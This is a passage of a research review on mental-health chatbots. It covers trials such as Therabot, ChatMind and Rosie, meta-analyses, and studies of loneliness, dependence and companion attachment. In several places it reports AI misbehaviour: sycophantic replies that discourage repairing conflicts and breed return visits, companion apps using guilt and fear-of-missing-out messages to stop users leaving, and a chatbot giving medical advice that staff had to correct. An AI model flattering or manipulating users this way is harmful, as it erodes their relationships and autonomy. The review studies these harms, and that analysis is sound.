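where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Dividing the 3.50 points by the standard deviation of people's changes, about 6.1, gives roughly 0.6 for depression. The trial's own figures at four weeks were 0.84 for anxiety (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for weight concerns (0.26 to 1.37). At eight weeks they were 0.79 and 0.63. The intervals are wide enough to include both fairly small and very large effects.

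Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope that the treatment would work could have influenced their ratings. About 27% were also receiving other treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compares the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy, but no group in the trial received that therapy, so his comparison relies on studies of other patients.

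Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it gave medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. The 95% of the group who used Therabot, about a hundred people, sent an average of 260 messages each over eight weeks, or about 26,000 in total. If it replied to each one, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000.

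The trial therefore tested a chatbot supported by a team. Heinz warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

People tend to join a trial when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Comparing chatbot users with people on a waiting list accounts for this, because both groups improve naturally by the same amount. But it doesn't account for the benefit of trying something new, getting daily prompts and having a team take an interest. Being told to wait may also discourage people or lead them to put off other steps to feel better.

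Suppose *N* is the improvement that would have happened anyway, *S* the effect of attention and hope, *T* the effect of the therapy's content and *W* the effect of being told to wait. Then

chatbot group = *N* + *S* + *T*

waiting list = *N* + *W*

difference = *S* + *T* − *W*.

With invented values of *N* = 4, *S* = 1.5, *T* = 1.5 and *W* = −0.5, the chatbot group improves by 7 points and the waiting-list group by 3.5. The difference of 3.5 points is about the same as in the Therabot trial, but only 1.5 of those points come from the therapy's content. If the comparison group had an equally engaging task, the difference would be close to *T* alone. Heinz and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by planning similar amounts of staff contact for both groups, but people on the waiting list still had nothing to use.

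*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no treatment, based on only three comparisons. It found no reliable difference between chatbots and another conversational program, but that result came from only two comparisons and was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

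Studies with no comparison group are weaker still. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health and measured their symptoms for up to ten weeks. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by more than four points in eight weeks without a chatbot, so a similar improvement in a study where everyone has one can't be attributed to the software.

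### Comparisons with ChatGPT, a workbook and group therapy

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. They recruited 185 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment and analysed data from 147 of them. Of these, 44 used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which concentrates on a client's goals and small next steps. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in the questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were told to complete nine sessions in three weeks.

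The table gives each chatbot's advantage over questionnaires alone, in standard deviations. Only the results in the first row were statistically significant.

| Outcome | ChatMind | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 |

ChatMind's advantage over the comparison group on the PHQ-9 was 2.67 points, and ChatGPT's was 2.47. Both are below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues give as the smallest change that matters to patients. The comparison group had nothing to do between questionnaires, so attention and hope could account for part of each advantage.

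The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, but one may still work better than the other. The confidence interval for the PHQ-9 runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, nearly as large as either chatbot's advantage over no treatment. The team had planned for only enough participants to detect a very large effect, and many dropped out. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, but one of its tables lists only 71 as not having dropped out.

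The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, the model in most of the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied. The two findings are compatible because nine short conversations may help the average person a little, even though very long use seriously harms a few people.

A harder test for a therapy chatbot is to compare it with a workbook that teaches the same therapy. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using an app from Limbic, whose software outscored human therapists in clinicians' ratings of single sessions. For six weeks, 322 American adults with raised anxiety or depression used the app, while another 218 received a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises.

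People given the app opened it 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but anxiety and depression fell by about as much in both groups. The authors, most of them at Limbic, had predicted that the app would reduce symptoms more, so their report that it didn't is more credible.

One possible explanation is that the exercises provide most of the benefit and people need only a modest amount of them. Another is that both groups would have improved without any help. We can't tell which is right because the trial had no untreated group. Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. Overall, people who used the software did not feel better than those who used a workbook, even though the software held their attention and displayed more skill in a transcript.

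A trial in university students had a more favourable result. Anat Schoshani and colleagues compared 12 weeks of a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy and a waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used the AI had lower anxiety at the end than those in group therapy. This is better evidence than another improvement over a waiting list, because the therapy group had contact with a therapist and with one another. It doesn't show that the platform would do better than individual therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* quotes the investigators as saying that such a program is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

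### A year-long trial in pregnant women and new mothers

The longest of these trials found no benefit. Norell and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026) recruited 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a chatbot called Rosie, and half got a children's book every month and optional contact with the study's staff.

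Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports that after 12 months the Rosie group scored 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9. The confidence intervals are consistent with an average benefit of at most about one point on either scale. Rosie also made no clear difference to emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception or sleep.

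This is a fairly precise result, but it has limited bearing on treatment. At the start, half the participants scored 2 or less for anxiety and 3 or less for depression, so most could not have improved as much as Therabot's users did. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a report on an earlier pilot, describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, not a therapy chatbot. The trial shows that giving such an app to mothers who are mostly well doesn't lower their average distress. The result could be different for a depressed mother using a chatbot designed to treat depression.

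Within the Rosie group, people who used the chatbot more slept half an hour longer but scored 1.63 points higher for anxiety. Anxious people may ask more questions, or the answers may give users more to worry about. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use at random and paid participants 50 cents a question, up to $45.

### Pooled results

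A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one average, giving more weight to the more precise results. On 30 November, Yesil (2026) reported in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* on a new meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. There are three other reviews from 2026. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* cover chatbots based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers chatbots used for depression. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) separated generative systems from rule-based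 ones, which follow decision trees and choose from prepared replies.

The table shows the average improvement in depression compared with the control groups, in standard deviations:

| Review | Studies | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots, reported by Yesil | 20 in the review | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 |
| *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability* | 27 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
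| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| *Therapeutic Interaction Features* | 11 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |
| Du and colleagues, rule-based | 15 in the whole review | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Du and colleagues, generative | 15 in the whole review | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |

In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, one standard deviation was about 5.7 points on the PHQ-9. Converted at that rate, the averages in the table range from about 1.2 to 3.1 points, all below the 3.3-point threshold. These averages could include people who improved a great deal as well as people who got worse.

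The evidence on anxiety is weaker. The 20-trial review found an improvement of 0.14, with an interval that includes zero, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found almost no improvement (0.03) across eight studies. Constant availability may make chatbots less effective for worry, perhaps because people can easily ask for reassurance again, but these reviews don't test that explanation.

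Even the positive results for depression are uncertain. Of the 20 trials of generative chatbots, 14 had a high risk of bias, four raised some concerns and two had a low risk. When the reviewers used a more cautious statistical method, the interval for depression widened to include no effect. The 27-trial review rated its evidence as low in certainty. Its confidence interval for the average effect is fairly narrow, but the true effect in a new trial could plausibly range from a slight worsening of 0.13 to an improvement of 1.23. These reviews also combine many different chatbots, so a good average result is weak evidence that any particular one works.

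Du and colleagues found a higher average effect for generative chatbots than for rule-based ones, but the interval for generative chatbots extends from a large harm to a very large benefit, so the results don't show that they work better. The rule-based average is smaller but better established, and it comes mainly from comparisons with no treatment. The 20-trial review found that people used generative chatbots more than rule-based ones, but, as in the Limbic trial, greater use is not evidence of better treatment. The review also found that generative chatbots showed more empathy than rule-based ones, but didn't produce a stronger therapeutic alliance (the bond and shared purpose between client and therapist) than other conversational programs did.

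### Who and what the trials leave out

Many of the people in the case reports could not have joined these trials. Adam Raine was under 18. Sophie Rottenberg already had a therapist, and the Limbic trial excluded anyone who was in psychological therapy or who reported being at risk of harming themselves. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and the review by Du and colleagues left out studies of people at risk of suicide or with psychotic or bipolar disorders. There are good ethical reasons for these exclusions, but because of them, a trial without a crisis provides little evidence of how the same chatbot would handle one.

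The trials also involve much lighter use than the cases that have caused alarm. Therabot's users spent about six hours with it in total, and the heaviest user sent 1,557 messages. One conversation in the logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots had 5,067 messages, counting both sides. Treatment lasted three to 12 weeks in all but the Rosie trial, and the 20-trial review found little follow-up beyond three months. If a chatbot's replies get worse or a user's dependence grows only after half a year, these trials would have ended too early to detect it.

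Only the trial by Kuta and colleagues tested a general-purpose chatbot on its own. The researchers relied on ChatGPT's built-in safeguards and asked participants each week to confirm that they had done their sessions. By contrast, staff read Therabot's replies, and Limbic's software checks each message for signs of a crisis. Results from monitored systems like these can't be applied to someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot every night without monitoring.

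Harm is also easy to miss if nobody looks for it systematically. The 20-trial review found that most trials reported very little about safety. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but a small trial can't rule out rare ones. If a serious harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance of seeing none among *n* users is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each user has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 60 people in the ChatGPT group, serious harm could affect as many as one user in 20 and the trial might still record no incidents. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users, several times as many as in any of these trials. People who got worse may also have been more likely to leave before the last questionnaire.

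The Limbic trial compared adverse events between the app and the workbook and found no difference. With little extra effort, trials could compare harms more fully by asking all participants, including those who stop using the chatbot, about suicidal thoughts, new unusual beliefs, changes in medication and contact with other people.

### When the alternative is no therapist

The strongest argument for therapy chatbots is that most people who need treatment don't get it. Jacobson estimates that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite research finding that 23% of people with depression in high-income countries receive minimally adequate treatment, compared with 8% in poorer countries. Waiting times for mental health services average more than three months.

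For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, a waiting list is close to the right comparison. It doesn't matter to her whether she feels better because of a CBT exercise or because something replied to her at two in the morning. An improvement of 3.5 points over waiting is a real gain for her, even if the therapy's content accounts for less than half of it. A small average benefit could also add up to a large total one across the many people whom therapists will never reach.

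This argument holds only if nothing else is available. A workbook is also cheap, needs no therapist and did as well as Limbic's app, and it can't agree with a delusion. People used the app more, but if they don't improve more, the extra use is a weak reason to accept the extra risk. The case for a chatbot would be stronger among people who can't or won't work through written exercises, for example because they read poorly or find it hard to start. The Limbic trial may have included few such people, because it required participants to be fluent in English and recruited them from a website where people take part in studies for pay.

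The argument also holds only if the chatbot doesn't keep people from getting care later. By one estimate that Kuta and colleagues cite, 58% of people with clinical-level problems seek no professional help, for reasons that include wanting to handle things alone and seeing little need for treatment. A chatbot might be the first step some of them are willing to take. It might also give others just enough relief that they give up a place on a waiting list for a more effective treatment. Comparing symptom scores after four weeks can't show which is more common.

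The third assumption is that a chatbot can be safe without the staff who are in short supply. If 1,600 people used Therabot as the trial's participants did, they would send about 400,000 messages in eight weeks, and staff would have to step in about 50 times a week. One provider could not read all those messages. Software could pick out the ones that need attention, but someone would still have to respond to them. The trial also didn't test a version in which staff saw only flagged messages.

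Therabot's developers also see a use for it alongside a human therapist. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz describes a patient who leaves a session with an exercise, such as facing a feared situation, and uses the chatbot as a guide. The clinician would already know the patient and could ask at the next session how the exercise went. This would provide some of the supervision that is missing when a chatbot is used alone, but it wouldn't help people who can't get a therapist.

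## Experiments and follow-up studies on dependence and loneliness

A chatbot can lower a user's depression score while the user sees less of their friends or finds it harder to get through an evening without it. Trials of therapy chatbots mostly measure symptoms, so they could miss these changes. Other researchers have studied loneliness and dependence directly, usually in people who weren't patients, with experiments of up to a month and surveys over about a year. Their results look contradictory, largely because they measured different outcomes and compared chatbots with different alternatives.

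### Loneliness, attachment and dependence

People feel lonely when they have less company or closeness than they want, so researchers measure loneliness by asking about it. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and a short version has three. Some surveys ask a single question, which is quick to answer, but the answer probably depends more on how the person's day has gone. Researchers can measure isolation by counting, for instance, how many dinners someone eats alone. But someone who eats alone every night may not mind, and someone who lives with other people may still feel lonely.

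A user who is attached to a chatbot feels close to it, turns to it for comfort and would miss it. Emotional dependence involves harm, such as being unable to cut back or seeing less of other people. Lonnie DiNello was strongly attached to her ChatGPT characters, but says she saw friends more often after creating them. A user can also be dependent on a chatbot without feeling any affection for it, for example if she can't sleep until it has repeatedly told her that her chest pain is nothing serious. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) cites a similar distinction, under which frequent use becomes problematic if it has bad consequences, gets out of the person's control or displaces activities they value.

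Questionnaires don't clearly distinguish attachment from dependence. In a 28-day experiment by MIT and OpenAI, the dependence scale covered bonding as well as craving, so a contented user who felt close to the chatbot could score fairly high. A second scale measured problematic use through signs of addiction such as preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control. Other studies measure only whether people say they would use the chatbot again. This is weak evidence of dependence, since people also return to services simply because they are good.

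### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In the MIT and OpenAI experiment reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned how people talked to it (by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice) and what they talked about (personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and there was no comparison group that didn't use it.

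A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of either assignment on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The March 2025 version reported some differences, including an apparent advantage for voice over text among lighter users, but the later result makes these hard to rely on. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted it more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it.

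The link with heavy use is weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned groups, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. If a participant's relationship ended in the second week, she might become lonelier by the end of the month and also spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT. In the data, heavy use would appear to have made her lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness on day 1 wouldn't correct this, because the break-up came later. Comparing the randomly assigned groups largely avoids this problem.

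The comparisons between assigned groups suggest that the choice of voice or text, and the kind of topic, made little difference over a month. They don't rule out an effect of ChatGPT itself, because they would also have shown no difference if ChatGPT had made all nine groups equally lonely.

### Who people would rather talk to

The same 981 people also said, before and after the month, whom they would choose for talking about personal issues. They answered separately for AI and for a human, so they could choose both. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report the answers by assigned topic:

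| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The personal group also shifted significantly further away from choosing a human. A large majority in every group would still have chosen a human.

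These groups already differed at the start. With about 330 people in each, random assignment would produce a gap as large as the one between 31.6% and 20.2% less than 1% of the time. One possible cause is selective dropout. The study enrolled 2,539 people, but the analysis excluded those who missed too many daily tasks, barely used the chatbot or skipped surveys. If people who disliked discussing their problems with ChatGPT were more likely to stop, those left in the personal group would be keener on AI than everyone originally assigned to it. Adjusting for starting preferences helps correct this bias but may not remove it.

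The same people showed no detectable change in loneliness or dependence over the month in which their preference changed. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and someone who says they would talk to an AI may not be calling friends any less often. The change in preference could be an early step towards less contact with friends, or it could mean only that people had learned what ChatGPT can do.

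Users who received more validation of their feelings from ChatGPT were more likely to choose AI afterwards, and those who received more expressions of empathy were less likely to choose a human. The team didn't assign these behaviours at random, and people who already liked confiding in ChatGPT would have shared more problems and so received more sympathy.

In two experiments, Shi and colleagues tested whether AI support seems better than human support when people haven't chosen it. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Most chose the AI (70% in one experiment, 63% in the other). The software then randomly assigned each person an AI or human partner for a five-minute text conversation and told them which they had. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The final analysis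 covered 944 people.

People who chose the AI and got it gave the most favourable ratings, scoring the conversation higher for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got the AI rated it about the same as others rated their human partners, except that they were somewhat more satisfied. An LLM judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the user had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. Earlier findings that people prefer AI empathy may therefore apply mainly to those who already favour AI.

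Even a single conversation affected later choices. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. But the human was an untrained stranger whom the researchers had paid to take part, and many people might prefer a chatbot to such a person. The experiments don't show that anyone would prefer a chatbot to a relative or close friend.

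### Does a chatbot's company relieve loneliness?

Talking to a chatbot can reduce loneliness for a short time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared several versions of a chatbot, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes the results. After one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic version, people's loneliness fell significantly, by about as much as after talking to another person. A version that was helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness slightly, and a deliberately useless one had no effect, so the benefit didn't come just from having something to type to. Loneliness also fell when people talked to the friendly version every day for a week.

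Over longer periods the results are less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, another texted a randomly chosen fellow student and a third wrote a short journal entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners.

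Li suggests that the students also needed someone to look after. They were more likely to return expressions of care when texting a person, and a chatbot has no troubles to sympathise with. A simpler explanation is that fellow students can meet in person. The students paired with each other were also the most likely to keep texting after the study. Those paired with Sam were less likely to, so many of them were evidently able to stop after two weeks with a very supportive chatbot.

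Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health (how connected people feel and how satisfied they are with their social lives) or relationships. A study of this size can easily miss a small effect, however. The smallest difference that a simple comparison of two groups of *n* people has an 80% chance of detecting is about

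2.8 × √(2 / *n*) standard deviations.

With 91 or 92 people in each group, this comes to 0.41. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower it, perhaps to 0.25, which is still larger than some effects that bigger studies have found.

Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano did find that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this pattern was absent among those who played word games. But the measure doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. Participants rated the effect from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers averaged |*x* − 4| over two questions, so answers of 1 and 7 both count as 3. The result suggests who is most affected by a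 companion, but it doesn't show whether the companion harms them.

In the largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 and adds that the AI group spent less time with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that such conversations might reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave people less inclined to go out.

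With so many participants, an effect can be statistically significant and still small. The trial, registered as *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, was planned to have about 8,000 people complete both surveys, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, or about an eighth of a point on a loneliness score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants themselves counted the days on which they had one.

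The comparison group also had no daily task. Going over personal problems every day for a month could make people gloomier even if they only wrote in a diary, and a third group that kept diaries would have tested this. The results may also depend on whether people choose to talk to an AI. Fréget's participants did so because researchers asked them to, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people liked AI support less when they hadn't chosen it. People who seek out a companion app could do better than Fréget's participants, though they might also use it far more.

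These results are compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, because relief after a conversation can fade before the next one. Someone could feel better after each of 28 conversations and still be slightly lonelier at the end of the month.

### Following users for a year

A month may be too short for habits to change. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship later and to disclose more to them. Those who kept up a high level of social use had lower well-being at the end.

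The researchers tested whether reduced contact with other people could explain the link. Their model multiplies two associations, in standard deviations:

(more intensive use → time with people in person) × (time with people in person → well-being) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

On a well-being scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a person whose intensity of use is one standard deviation above average would score about a quarter of a point lower through this route. This effect is very small, though it could be larger for extreme users if the relationship isn't linear.

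The figures don't support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. After accounting for in-person contact, the association between intensity of chatbot use and well-being was still −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect association through in-person contact. It wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but that doesn't show it was zero. The order of events is also uncertain, because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, contact and well-being at the same time. Depression, for example, may lead a person to stay at home and talk to a chatbot.

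Dropout is also a problem, since 63% of the original sample didn't complete the second survey. People whose lives had improved may have lost interest in a survey about chatbots, which would make long-term use look more harmful than it is. Those who were doing worst may have been unable to face the survey, which would make long-term use look safer than it is. Another 108 people returned but had stopped using Character.AI, which shows that many people leave a companion app without help.

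Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had more chances to see which change came first. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In simplified form, such a study fits two equations, where *L* is loneliness, *U* is social use of chatbots and the numbers mark successive surveys:

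*L*₂ = *a* × *L*₁ + *b* × *U*₁ + error

*U*₂ = *c* × *U*₁ + *d* × *L*₁ + error

If *b* is positive, greater use comes before greater loneliness. If *d* is positive, greater loneliness comes before greater use.

Folk and Dunn found that increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. These results could come from a damaging cycle between loneliness and chatbot use, or from the single question being more sensitive to passing moods. Folk and Dunn urge caution because they hadn't planned the analyses in advance.

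### Do chatbots displace people, or do lonely people seek chatbots?

CRÉDOC, a French research institute, found in a survey that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes feel lonely often or always, compared with 18% of everyone else. A single survey can't show whether chatbots made these people lonely or whether they turned to chatbots because they were already lonely.

Taking AI away from people who already use it is a more direct test. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and paid them to do so. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' accounts for new ChatGPT messages.

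Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more social support and saw more people in person. They didn't work longer hours, and their mood and overall well-being didn't change significantly. When Zhao and colleagues surveyed people again two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. By then, the change in recorded ChatGPT use didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a lasting cut in use may not explain the difference in loneliness.

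Only 3.2% of the participants' earlier ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Most participants used it chiefly for work and practical tasks. Some wrote afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. The experiment therefore supports the idea that ChatGPT replaces small favours that give people a reason to talk, which is not the kind of displacement people usually worry about. About 42% of the comments from the 14-day group described better social interactions, and another 42% reported little or no change.

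Participants knew which group they were in, which could have influenced how lonely they said they felt. The dropout rate was also higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the 14-day group (14%). Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but such an adjustment can't fully make up for the missing answers.

The explanations are compatible, and the studies bear on them differently:

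| Explanation | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots displace people | Zhao and colleagues: more contact and less loneliness without AI | Mostly practical use |
| | Fréget and colleagues: more dinners alone with daily AI conversations | Comparison group had no daily task |
| | Zhang and colleagues: heavier users had less in-person contact | Use, contact and well-being measured together |
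| Lonely people seek chatbots | Folk and Dunn: less connected people later used chatbots more | Unplanned analysis |
| Both, in a cycle | Folk and Dunn: evidence in each direction | Each direction appeared on a different measure |
| Something else causes both | Fang and colleagues: heavy use went with worse outcomes, but assigned conditions made no clear difference | No group without a chatbot |

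Of the two experiments that changed how much people used AI, one added AI conversations and the other removed AI. Both found effects in the direction expected from displacement, so some displacement is likely real. However, the known effect on loneliness is small and the gap in the French survey is very wide, so much of that gap probably reflects who turns to chatbots in the first place.

### Following advice, and coming back for more

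A chatbot's advice could also affect relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. It also cites work by Landes and colleagues showing that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons given for it were bad. But people's ability to judge reasons is limited protection in a personal dispute, because a chatbot that has heard only one side can still give plausible reasons for supporting it.

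In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people were less willing to repair a conflict with someone after discussing it with a sycophantic AI than after discussing it with a less agreeable version. This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A husband who leaves a chat convinced he was right has less reason to apologise to his wife. His marriage could suffer even if he uses the chatbot for only ten minutes a week, and a study that measured only time spent with it would not detect the harm.

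People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to return. *Promotes Dependence* is a strong title for this last result, since the team measured an intention to come back, not difficulty in staying away. The combination is still worrying, because people wanted to return to the version that left them less inclined to make peace.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt and the fear of missing out, when a user tried to say goodbye. In a sample of the general population, these messages significantly increased engagement with the chatbot. An app that interferes with leaving makes it harder for an attached user to cut back, although staying for a few more messages is not in itself dependence.

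A chatbot can also seek a relationship without flattering or pressuring anyone, for example by expressing affection or talking about "us". Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this tendency inside a model. While a language model works, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that goes with a certain style of reply and add some of it at each step:

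*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*,

where *h* is the model's usual list, *v* is the direction for relationship-seeking and λ sets the strength. A positive λ makes the replies more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes the model avoid a relationship. The experiment ran for 20 daily sessions. The team also randomly assigned whether the conversations were emotional or political and whether the AI was personalised.

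Differences between Replika users and ChatGPT users could have many causes, because the products differ in their models, customers and marketing. Changing λ addresses this problem by altering one tendency in the same model, and testing several values shows whether a stronger tendency has a stronger effect. Zhao and colleagues cite the experiment among those that found limited evidence of changes in well-being over a few weeks. It would take much longer to learn whether such a chatbot makes people dependent.

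### When a companion changes or disappears

Attachment can become painful when the company behind a chatbot replaces the model, loses its memory or shuts it down. DiNello, for example, was distressed when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Namvarpour and colleagues found more examples on Reddit while studying teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. They collected 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence, trouble at school and chatbots replacing friends. They also wrote about platform changes and service interruptions. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief.

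The paper describes three things that make a companion chatbot feel like a person: it responds to what the user has just written, appears to share a past with them, and seems to have a mind of its own. A software update can suddenly disrupt all three. If the new version forgets a private joke, the user may feel that a friend has stopped recognising them, while the company may see only a change in how the software stores notes.

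The posts can't show how many teenagers go through this. The team searched for terms linked to attachment, distress and overuse, then instructed a language model to favour passages about dependence and replacing human support. Teenagers who use a companion app casually and have nothing to report would rarely appear. A classifier also had to judge from the text whether each writer was probably aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

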